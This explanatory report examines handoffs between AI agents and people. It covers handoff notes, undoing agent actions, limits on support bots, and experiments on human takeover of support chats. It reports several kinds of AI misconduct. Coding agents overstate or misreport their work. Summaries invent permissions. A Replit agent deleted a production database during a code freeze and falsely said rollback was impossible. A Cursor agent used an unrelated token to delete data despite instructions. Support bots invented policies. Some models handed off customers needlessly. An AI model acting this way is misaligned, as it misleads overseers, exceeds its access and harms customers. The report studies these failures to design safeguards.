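The log helped when a cheap model took over from a strong one. The cheap Claude model solved 65.6% of tasks with the strong model's log and 60.9% without it, and the cheap GPT model solved 81.0% with it and 75.4% without it. This may explain why the log did so well in *Handoff Debt*, where none of the successors was clearly stronger than the model it replaced. Neither Gemma nor Devstral outperformed Qwen there when each had only the files.

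An experienced developer who takes over from a struggling agent is probably more like the strong model. If she begins with the agent's theory of the bug, she may pursue the same wrong idea. KC and Budathoki found that some AI successors relied on the first model's interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach. A note can reduce this risk by giving the facts first and the AI's theory last, labelled as a theory. The developer could also look at the failing test before she reads the theory.

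### How notes mislead

When an AI writes the handoff note, it is describing its own failure, and AI systems often describe their work too favourably. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, reports a test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, but their write-ups overstated the results.

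Overstatement is also common in everyday programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the logs of what the agents had done, and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

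The researchers also analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% of these claims overstated what the work had achieved. The agents had often done real work, which made the false claims more convincing. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

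A similar mismatch appears in *AgentSWE* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the final file differed from every version the model had run. A handoff note that lists a passing test should therefore identify the version that passed.

Notes can also mislead by omission. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and describe how they did it. All the files would have fitted in each model's working memory, but the agent left at least one unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed that the review was complete, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and only about one in five disclosed it.

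Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. These rates cannot be generalised to all agent work, because the researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. Still, they show why "I checked all the files" is a poor entry for a handoff note unless a log supports it.

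A summary can also record permissions that nobody gave. When an agent's conversation grows too long, many tools have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked such summaries against a record of what the agent was allowed to do in simulated office and coding tasks. Two small open models wrote a false permission in 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries, and an invented restriction in 1.2% and 2.4%. The true rates may be higher because the AI readers that confirmed the errors looked only at summaries a simple program had flagged. These rates are far below 37% partly because Chu counted only errors about permissions and requirements.

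Such errors are rare but can do a lot of damage. In one case, a colleague had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, and the summary mentioned only the approval. When Chu replaced false approvals with neutral text, the next model took an unauthorised action in 7 of 120 runs instead of 24. In a later set of runs, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48. A support worker who reads "supervisor approved a $500 refund" might also act on it without asking the supervisor.

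None of these error rates comes from customer support. A shop could measure its own rates by comparing a sample of notes with the chats and payment records. The review form in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) has separate questions on whether a summary correctly describes the customer's issue, the promises made to her and the other actions taken. Separate questions are useful because a false "refunded in full" costs the customer $60, while a vague description of the coat does little harm.

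### Filling the note from records

The best protection is to have software, not the AI, fill in every field it can. For the structured notes in *Handoff Debt*, ordinary code listed the changed files, the latest test command and its result, and whether the task was still unfinished. The model wrote the rest, including its understanding of the problem, what remained uncertain and what to do next.

For the refund note, the payment system can supply the records of the $120 refund and the three failed attempts. For the invoice note, the version history can supply the list of changed files, and the test program can supply the wrong total. The AI still has to explain what it was trying to do and what it had not checked, because no log records either.

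Records can mislead too, because a field filled from a log repeats any mistake in the log. A true result can also appear next to a claim it doesn't support, as the health check did. Yang and colleagues propose that, with each claim of success, the agent state the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. Instead of "tax rounding fixed", the agent would write "the new rounding function passes its own test; the invoice-total test still fails". The researchers have not tested whether this format changes what readers do.

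Another AI model can check the parts the AI writes. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. A company could run such a checker before the note reaches a person, but about one unfaithful claim in eight would still get through. The person should therefore verify whatever her next action depends on. For example, the support worker should look at the payment record herself before sending $60.

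Clearer instructions can also prevent some errors. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agent's instructions with one explaining where approval requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

### What support platforms pass on

Commercial support platforms mostly pass on the conversation. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes three of them, citing the companies' documentation. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables, which are pieces of information the system has stored separately. Companies using Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary of the conversation and what Fin tried. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full history when it escalates an email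 conversation, and the employee replies in the same thread.

For the coat refund, the variables could be the most useful part if the shop had set one up for the amount already refunded. A transcript would help only if the bot had mentioned the $120 in the chat. A summary would be quicker to read, but it would be the AI's account of its own failure.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the documentation describes how these products deliver information but not any test of whether the recipient understood it. A support worker with three customers waiting may open the note, see "refund approved" and tell the customer that everything is fine. In that case, *i* would have failed even though the platform delivered the right information.

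### Testing the handover

Zhu and colleagues propose a design they call "distributed expertise with tested handover" for passing responsibility between people or teams. It works as follows:

1. The organisation decides who needs to understand which part of the work, and records whom to ask about each part.
2. Before the receiving team takes over, its members explain what they are responsible for and what remains unresolved. They also apply what they know to the work and show that they can find and combine the expertise they need.
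3. Someone records any gaps, gets them clarified and updates the shared records.
4. The organisation repeats the check when people leave or the assumptions change.

Zhu and colleagues have not tested this proposal with a real team. They caution that repeating information back correctly doesn't prove full understanding. Passing the check also doesn't give the team authority to take over, which someone else still has to grant.

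The full procedure suits a team that inherits an AI system, but it is far too slow for a $60 refund. A support desk could instead ask the worker how much the customer has already received, and have the software compare her answer with the payment log before the refund button unlocks. A developer could predict what the failing test will show before she runs it. If she expects $107.25 and gets $10,725.00, she learns before changing anything that she doesn't yet understand the state of the program.

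Asking even one 20-second question on all of the shop's 200 contacts an hour would take 67 minutes of staff time every hour, which is more than one extra worker could provide. The shop could ask it only when the bot has already moved money, because a misunderstanding then could lead to paying the customer twice.

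## What can still be undone

A support worker may know exactly what the bot has done and still be unable to fix it. She needs a state from which she can continue or reverse the work, and *r* in the chain is the chance that such a state still exists.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, as when a developer discards an agent's edit on a separate branch (a parallel version of the code). It is compensable if nobody can erase it but a second action can make up for it. For example, a shop that refunds $60 too much can claim the money back, although the customer may have spent it. An action is irreversible if it causes a loss that nobody can undo or make up for. Examples are deleting a record that has no backup, disclosing a secret, and making a promise that a customer then relies on.

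The same action can move from one kind to another:

| Action | Easiest to undo | Hardest to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an invoice | A recent backup exists elsewhere | No backup exists |
| Refunding too much | The payment has not left the shop | The customer has spent it and won't reply |
| Misstating a policy | She has not read the message | She has bought a ticket because of it |
| Converting a database | Nobody has used it since | Thousands of new invoices have arrived |
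| Exposing a password | Nobody has seen it, and the company replaces it | A stranger has used it to copy customer records |

Most actions get harder to undo with time. If a company backs up its database every 24 hours and someone deletes the database, restoring the last backup loses 12 hours of records on average. If an agent has instead been corrupting records for 60 days, the company can either restore an older backup and lose 60 days of good records, or correct the bad ones by hand. A silent failure therefore weakens *r* as well as *d*.

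For an irreversible action, *r* is zero, so the company has to stop it beforehand, either with an approval prompt or by denying the AI the means to take it.

### What the coding tools restore

A developer can have the agent work on its own branch and submit the result as a draft pull request, which marks the work as unfinished. The main program stays the same until someone merges the changes, so the developer can discard them without affecting it. But a branch protects only the project's files. If the agent converts the live database while working on a branch, deleting the branch doesn't reverse the conversion. If the agent publishes a password there, the password may still be exposed after the branch is deleted, so the developer has to replace it.

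Claude Code saves a checkpoint of the code before each of the user's prompts, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user can pick an earlier prompt from a menu and restore the code, the conversation or both. The tool keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Because checkpoints are made only when the user sends a prompt, an agent that works for two hours on a single prompt creates none during that time.

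They also cover only some changes. Claude Code tracks edits made with its own editing tools, but not files changed by shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). It usually doesn't restore edits made by subagents (helper agents it starts) or changes the user makes outside the tool. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control, such as Git, for permanent history.

These gaps could make the invoice case worse. Suppose the agent changed the four files with its editing tools but converted the database with a shell command. When it stopped, four of the seven files read the database correctly. If the developer rewinds, those four go back to expecting dollars while the database stays in cents, so all seven files misread the amounts.

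A test copy of the database would have let the agent make this mistake harmlessly, provided the agent had no way to reach the real one. A password left in a file may be enough to give it access. If the copy lacks unusual records, such as the few old invoices in euros, a conversion may also succeed in testing and fail on the live data.

The last layer is a staged release, in which a new version serves a small share of users first. Suppose a company sends 100 invoices an hour and gives the new version 5% of them. After four hours, a bad version has produced 20 wrong invoices instead of 400. With automatic rollback, monitoring software restores the old version if errors pass a set limit. But a wrong tax amount may not count as an error, and then the release goes ahead to everyone. Rolling back also doesn't recall the 20 invoices, and the old version may be unable to read data the new one has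 stored.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible.

It was wrong. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported in a 19 July post, quoted by the AI Incident Database, that "the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

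When an agent's report is wrong, it usually overstates what the agent achieved, but this one overstated the damage. Someone who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding records that a single rollback could restore. After a failure, the person taking over should look up the recovery options in the platform's documentation or ask its staff, and check what a rollback will remove. Replit's rollback discarded every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including good ones.

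Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 and took nine seconds. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the system, when it found that a login credential did not match. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, the agent then found an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses and stored in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The volume held the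 production database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

Crane noticed the problem and alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could restore was three months old. The next day was a Saturday, and customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

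Crane published his account before the data was recovered. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company kept separate "disaster backups" at another site. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The data therefore still existed on the Saturday, but nobody could tell Crane that, and the three-day delay did harm that no backup could reverse.

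Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the agent sent its command through the API (the interface that programs use), which deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the API now waits 48 hours too. If the API had done so in April, Crane could have cancelled the deletion with more than 47 hours to spare. The delay would not help a company that noticed a deletion after the 48 hours had passed.

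Crane and Railway disagree about some of the causes. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the website did not make it obvious which to choose. Both accounts support giving an agent a token that works only in the test environment. Cursor's instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless requested, but it ran one anyway.

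### Promises that customers rely on

A support bot can do irreversible harm without changing any data. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied on time. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

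By the time a person took over, Moffatt had already taken the flights. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the bot. That protected later customers, but Moffatt could only be compensated, and the airline offered a $200 coupon.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, calling the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website". It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare with taxes and fees. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total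 to $812.02. A support worker with the authority to pay the difference could have settled the matter a year earlier.

A German court ruled similarly in May 2026. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had falsely told users that its two doctors were qualified specialists. When a consumer group complained, the clinic switched the bot off at once, then added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm still barred the clinic from making the claims. According to the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, the ease of the repair was evidence that the clinic had controlled the bot all along. The court allowed an appeal.

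DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) had found no similar decision in the United States by June. But a California law passed in 2025 bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

A Chinese case had the opposite outcome. A user asked a chatbot about a university, and the chatbot invented a campus, then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in January 2026 that the promise did not bind the developer, which had not authorised the system to make commitments on its behalf. Neither side appealed, according to the lawyer Ivy Liang. The case is probably a poor guide for shops, because the bot was a general assistant and was not answering questions about its owner's prices or refunds. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that a customer may reasonably trust a company's support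 bot, given its official role and branding.

Some of the damage never leads to a court case. In April 2025, users of Cursor complained that switching devices logged them out. The support bot, which signed its emails "Sam", told them the subscription covered only one device "as a core security feature", eWeek reported. Cursor had no such policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions as the news spread.

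Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, corrected the claim on Reddit and apologised. The company refunded the developer who had raised the issue, began labelling AI replies and fixed the bug behind the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The company could not unsend the emails or make customers come back. The false answer may also have delayed the repair, because people reporting the fault received a reply that the software was working as intended.

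### Limits on a support bot

A shop can reduce these risks by limiting what the bot can do before anyone checks.

**Spending limits** cap the loss if they apply to the total as well as to each refund. Suppose the invented shop's bot may refund up to $100 at a time, and a bug makes it wrongly refund $90 in a quarter of the 800 contacts it resolves each hour. It would lose $18,000 an hour without breaking the limit. A cap of $5,000 an hour on all refunds would stop the bot within 17 minutes. The cap would also delay legitimate refunds on the busiest day after Christmas, so someone has to be able to raise it.

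**Delayed execution** makes a payment reversible for a while. If the shop holds each refund for an hour, a worker can cancel a wrong one without asking the customer to return the money. The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake, and customers have to wait even when the bot is right.

**Drafts held for approval** go out only when a person sends them. At one minute each, checking drafts for all 800 contacts would occupy more than 13 people, and they would soon approve drafts without reading them. The shop could instead hold only messages that grant an exception or promise money.

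**Limits on promises** are harder to enforce because customers can ask for anything, in any words. The German clinic's filter catches only one word, so a bot could still call the doctors "leading experts". It is safer for the shop's software to supply any sentence that commits the shop to something. The bot could choose from approved statements of the returns policy, and the payment system could fill in the amounts. In the coat case, the bot would have told the customer that $120 was on its way and that a person would arrange the other $60. Instead, it promised her the full $180 before it was clear whether the gift card would work.

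### Stopping safely

Sometimes an agent needs a person and nobody answers. Abdelwahab observes that a human who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. His company had an interest in blaming the agent, but the PocketOS deletion fits his description. If the agent had stopped at the mismatched credential, PocketOS would have lost only progress on a routine task.

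An agent can follow a fixed procedure:

1. Before starting, it identifies the steps that would do harm if left half-finished, and asks its questions about them then.
2. If it asks for permission and gets no answer within a set time, it treats the silence as a refusal.
3. It finishes or reverses the step in progress, whichever it can check.
4. It pauses anything that would act on unfinished work, such as a nightly job that emails invoices.
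5. It saves a handoff note, stops retrying and gives up its access.

Doing nothing is not always the safest choice. If a program is sending wrong invoices, pausing it is better than leaving it running until Monday. The team should decide in advance which state is safe and give the agent permission to put the system in that state, but not to make other changes.

A support bot needs to leave unfinished work in a state that can wait for hours, because even California's 15-minute rule lets a company call the customer back later. While the customer with the coat waits for her call, the record should show $120 paid and $60 owed, and the bot should not try the gift card again. A half-finished refund is fairly harmless because each part is useful by itself, so she can spend the $120 while she waits for the rest.

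A partly finished database conversion is worse than one that never started. Suppose the invoice agent had stopped earlier, while still converting the amounts. The database holds 10,000 invoices averaging $100, and the agent multiplies each amount by 100 to turn dollars into cents. It stops after converting 6,200 invoices, leaving the other 3,800 in dollars.

The true total is $1,000,000. The old program treats every amount as dollars, so it reads the converted invoices as 100 times too large and reports $62.38 million, which somebody will surely question. The new program treats every amount as cents, so it reads the other 3,800 invoices as 100 times too small and reports $623,800, which could be mistaken for the real total in a bad year.

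The developer cannot repair this by looking at the numbers, because an entry of 450 might mean $450 or $4.50. If she runs the conversion again from the start, she multiplies the first 6,200 amounts by 100 a second time. If she divides everything by 100, she ruins the 3,800 that were still right. Restoring a backup works, but it removes any invoices that have arrived since the backup was made.

One protection is to run the conversion as a transaction, so that the database makes all 10,000 changes or none. If the conversion is interrupted, every amount stays in dollars. But a transaction covers only the database, so it would not have helped in the original case, where the agent had converted every invoice but three of the seven files were still written for dollars. A large transaction can also block other programs while it runs.

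A slower method lets the work stop almost anywhere:

1. Add an empty column for cents next to the dollar column.
2. Change the program so that each new or corrected invoice fills in both.
3. Fill in the cents for the old invoices, in batches.
4. Check that the cents are 100 times the dollars in every row.
5. Switch the seven files to the new column, one at a time.
6. Delete the dollar column once nothing has used it for a month.

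If the agent now stops after 6,200 invoices, the other 3,800 have a blank in the new column. The program still reads dollars, so customers get correct invoices. The developer can fill in the blanks or drop the new column. If the agent stops during step 5 after switching four of the seven files, those four read cents, the other three read dollars, and all seven get the correct amounts.

Only step 6 destroys anything, so it should wait for a person. The accountant's monthly report, which the agent did not know about, would keep working through the first five steps. A log of which programs read the dollar column would show the report within the month, before anyone deleted the numbers it needs.

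## What happens when people take over support chats

The most detailed evidence on how well people rescue failed support chats comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace in China. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned some of Taobao's support workers to supervise an AI agent while the others worked without it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, which came out in May 2026, covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats.

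### The Taobao experiment

Taobao's support workers are remote gig workers who handle about three chats at once. A simple chatbot sorts customers' problems first, and those it cannot solve go to the workers. The new AI agent could take on only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study. For the 302 workers in the treatment group, these chats went as follows:

1. The AI worked out the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions and proposed a solution from Taobao's standard procedures.
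2. A worker could watch the chat while she dealt with her other customers. Two programs also watched it, one for signs of frustration and one for requests that the AI could not handle.
3. If either program raised an alarm, or the worker decided to step in, she took over and finished the chat herself.

In one example, a customer had paid 653 yuan for a product but got only 598 back. The AI looked at a screenshot and replied that the refund had gone through without a problem. The worker who took over asked for the order number, found that the missing money was a service fee, and refunded that too.

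The same 302 workers handled all the chats that were unsuitable for the AI. The 345 workers in the control group handled both suitable and unsuitable chats without the AI.

Workers earned a set amount per chat. For unsuitable chats, Alibaba multiplied this by a bonus that depended on service quality. For suitable chats, the paper describes payment by volume and mentions no such bonus, so workers may have had little financial reason to spend extra time on a chat they took over.

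The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the first two weeks of August, before the AI started, and the 17 days that followed. This comparison cancels out lasting differences between workers and anything that affected everyone, such as a sale. They counted a repeat contact when a customer came back about the same issue within seven days.

| Effect of the AI | Suitable chats | Unsuitable chats | All chats |
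|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15% shorter | 2% shorter | 3% shorter |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (could be chance) |
| Repeat contacts | +2.3 points (could be chance) | +0.2 points (could be chance) | +0.3 points (could be chance) |

For the suitable chats, the data are compatible with anything from slightly fewer repeat contacts to about 5 percentage points more. When the researchers analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. Their conclusion that the AI had little effect on whether customers' problems got solved is therefore too confident for these chats.

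Ratings also rose slightly on chats that the AI never touched. The researchers attribute this to the AI freeing workers to concentrate on these customers. Workers switched away from these chats less often, but this saved only about six seconds of absence per chat, compared with an average absence of over three minutes. The bonus may have contributed, since it gave workers a reason to give any spare attention to the chats where quality counted toward it.

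Unsuitable chats were 16 times as common, so this small gain outweighs the larger loss in total. Per 10,000 chats, customers with unsuitable problems would give about 860 more rating points, and customers with suitable ones about 240 fewer. A manager who looked only at the overall average would miss that the customers who dealt with the AI were clearly less satisfied.

### Technical and emotional failures

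To see when rescues worked, the researchers took 11,069 chats that the AI had started and matched each one with a similar chat that a control worker had handled alone. They matched on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's past performance and how upset the customer's first message sounded. The table shows how each group of AI chats differed from its matches:

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
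|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the request was beyond the AI | 44.1% | 21% longer | +0.4 points (could be chance) | −0.007 (could be chance) |
| Emotional escalation: the program detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Human-initiated takeover: the worker stepped in before any alarm | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |
| No escalation: the AI finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | −0.6 points (could be chance) | −0.858 |

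The durations here differ from the paper's because the researchers analysed the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small effects. A coefficient of 0.408 means that chats lasted e<sup>0.408</sup> = 1.50 times as long, or 50% longer, not 40.8%. Likewise, −0.646 means 48% shorter, not 64.6%.

Customers in technical takeovers waited longer for a solution than those who dealt with a person throughout, but they were about as satisfied and no more likely to come back.

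Takeovers of emotional chats went badly on every measure. The drop in ratings may be somewhat exaggerated, because customers rated 23% of the chats in this comparison and only 15% to 17% in the others, and angry customers may be more likely to leave a rating. But repeat contacts, which were counted for every chat, also rose.

The most surprising drop in ratings was in chats that no human took over. No alarm went off, and no worker saw a reason to step in. These chats took about half as long, but ratings fell almost as much as after an emotional escalation. Repeat contacts did not rise, so the researchers suspect that the AI's style of communication lowered the ratings.

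When each group's change in rating is weighted by its share of chats, chats that the AI finished alone account for about two thirds of the total fall in ratings. Emotional escalations account for less than a fifth, so most of the fall would have happened even with a perfect method for winning back angry customers.

### What the matching cannot settle

Alibaba assigned workers to the AI at random, but chats did not fall into the four groups at random. Chats were put in the emotional group because the customer became upset. They were matched with chats that began in a similar way, and most of the customers in those chats probably stayed calm. The emotional group would therefore look worse than its matches even if the AI upset no more people than a human worker would. The drop of 0.928 combines the harm done by the AI, the limited success of the human takeover and the presence of some customers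 who would have been angry with anyone.

The researchers could separate these better by also running the frustration program on the control workers' chats. They could then compare customers who became upset with an AI to those who became upset with a person.

Two of the other results are more convincing because selection alone should have produced the opposite. Chats with a technical escalation had turned out harder than they first seemed, yet they went no worse than the chats they were matched with. Ratings were much worse than average for chats without any escalation, although these had apparently gone smoothly and should have been rated better than average.

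The human-initiated takeovers are harder to interpret. Stepping in early seems to help, but workers may have chosen chats they knew they could fix. Ratings fell less in these chats than in the emotional group, but there were so few ratings that the difference could easily be due to chance. Repeat contacts were 3.2 points lower for these chats and 6 points higher for the emotional group, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

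### Do workers give up on angry customers?

The researchers argue that emotional rescues fail partly because workers try less hard when a chat looks lost. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, compares this to learned helplessness, a passivity that comes from believing one's actions make no difference. The researchers base their argument on what workers did after taking over. An AI model graded the content of the workers' messages, and human graders who checked 500 chats mostly agreed with it.

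| After the takeover | Technical | Human-initiated | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| Exchanges with the worker | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 60% | 43% |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
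| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 57% | 44% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |

The largest difference between emotional and technical chats was in the worker's share of exchanges. That share was lower in emotional chats mainly because the worker joined later, so it is a poor measure of effort. If 5.1 exchanges were 43% of a typical emotional chat, the AI had already had about seven before the worker joined, compared with about three before a technical escalation.

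The differences in reply delay and number of exchanges between technical and emotional rescues were small enough to be due to chance. Slower replies can also help. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas in which 138 support workers had AI-suggested replies. When a worker answered very quickly after a bot had failed, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood.

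That leaves one fewer message in ten, and lower scores for seeking information, offering solutions and taking the initiative. These differences are probably real, but giving up is only one possible cause:

- The customer may have left. A worker cannot keep helping someone who has closed the chat.
- The customer may already have answered the obvious questions during seven exchanges with the AI.
- The problem may have been harder to solve, which would lower the score for solutions however hard the worker tried.
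- The grading model had instructions to score low when a very short chat gave it little evidence, so a customer who left early could also make the worker look passive.

Pay could produce the same behaviour without helplessness. A worker who earns the same for every rescue loses money by spending longer on one that will probably fail. The workers also had little opportunity to learn that rescues were hopeless, because the 302 of them took over 972 chats after an emotional alarm, about three each in 17 days. They may already have believed it after years of dealing with angry customers, but chat records cannot show what they believed.

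Workers also showed as much empathy to upset customers as to others, which does not fit well with the idea that they had stopped caring. One missing message in ten seems too little to explain most of a drop of nearly a full point on a five-point scale. The customers' anger, and the time it had to build, probably matter more.

If so, taking over earlier would help more than working harder after the takeover. The experiment doesn't prove this, because a customer who is furious after seven exchanges may have shown no sign of anger after two. Alibaba could test it by lowering the alarm's threshold for a random half of chats and comparing the results of all chats in each half, including those where no alarm went off.

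### A takeover on a fixed day

A debt collection experiment avoids selection bias because the takeover did not depend on how the earlier conversations had gone. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that phones customers who miss a payment. Each month, the lender picked a random tenth of newly overdue loans above 300 yuan. An AI called half of these borrowers until people took over on day six, while people called the other half from the start.

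By day five, the AI had recovered less money than people had, with a gap equal to 12% of the overdue amount. After people took over from the AI, the gap shrank to 2% by day ten and 0.8% by day 30. People can therefore close most of the gap even when they take over late.

However, the last 0.8% barely shrank over the next 11 months. For a year afterwards, borrowers whom the AI had called were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each monthly payment. When an inexperienced person made the first call instead, the loss mostly disappeared within days. Contact with the AI may have made borrowers feel less obliged to pay, which a better human takeover could not easily fix.

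Debt collection differs from support because the company wants something from the customer. The AI was also an older voice system, whose biggest improvement came in 2021. But the result of that upgrade applies wherever people take over from AI. The lender assigned the old and new versions at random, and the new one recovered 3 percentage points more by day five. People who took over from it then recovered 3 points less on day six, so the total was about the same. The better AI had collected from the easier borrowers and left the harder ones, as Bainbridge would have predicted. If a support team's success rate falls after an upgrade, its manager should check whether the cases have changed before blaming the team.

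### What has changed since 2024

People had to take over 65% of the chats that Taobao's AI started, even though it received only the most standard problems. Current models can handle many more kinds of problem, so that rate and the mix of technical and emotional failures can't be used to predict what a support desk would see today. If the AI now solves most of the technical problems itself, angry customers could make up a larger share of the chats that people take over.

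Newer systems may also hand chats to a person when they shouldn't. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 models on simulated customers with different temperaments. When models could hand off to a person, they did so in 31.2% of chats with a type of customer who kept talking after the model had given its decision, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Of those 179 handoffs, 152 were mistakes. In one case, three models answered the customer's question from information they had already looked up, while the other 17 passed it to a manager.

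Taobao's system tended to wait too long before transferring frustrated customers to a worker, while these models transferred persistent customers too early. A worker who receives one of these persistent customers may have an easy job, because the answer is already in the record, but she is then unavailable to someone with a real problem.

The main finding that should apply elsewhere is that the reason for a takeover matters. A person can supply an ability the AI lacks almost as well late in a chat as early, but she can't undo a bad experience the customer has already had. A support desk should therefore measure the results of takeovers separately for each type of trigger, and record how long the AI had been talking before the person took over.

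### Abandoned customers who count as successes

Few companies could see these effects in their own figures, because most have no control group. Many rely on the containment rate, which counts a customer who gives up as a success.

Suppose the invented shop's AI contains 800 of 1,000 contacts an hour. It solves 640 of them, while 100 customers come back within a week and 60 give up for good. The shop reports 80% containment, but the AI has solved only 64% of contacts. Suppose the shop then hides the button for reaching a person, and 50 of the 200 customers who would have used it give up. Containment rises to 85% and the staff are less busy, but the AI solves no more problems than before.

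Suppliers of support bots define "resolved" in ways that can include chats where the customer got no help. Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 for each chat that its bot, Fin, resolves. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a chat counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. The chat therefore counts even if she leaves in frustration, unless Fin detects her frustration and transfers her to a person. It also counts if she asks for a person but stops replying when Fin first asks for more details. Intercom cancels the charge if she returns to the same conversation, but a phone call the next day would not trigger that rule.

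Other suppliers separate confirmed successes from presumed ones. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* describes two such categories in Copilot Studio. A chat is "resolved confirmed" when the user agrees that it succeeded, and it can be "resolved implied" merely because the session timed out with nothing pending. Microsoft also counts a chat as escalated whether or not it reaches a person, so a company could have a healthy escalation rate even if nobody answered the escalated chats.

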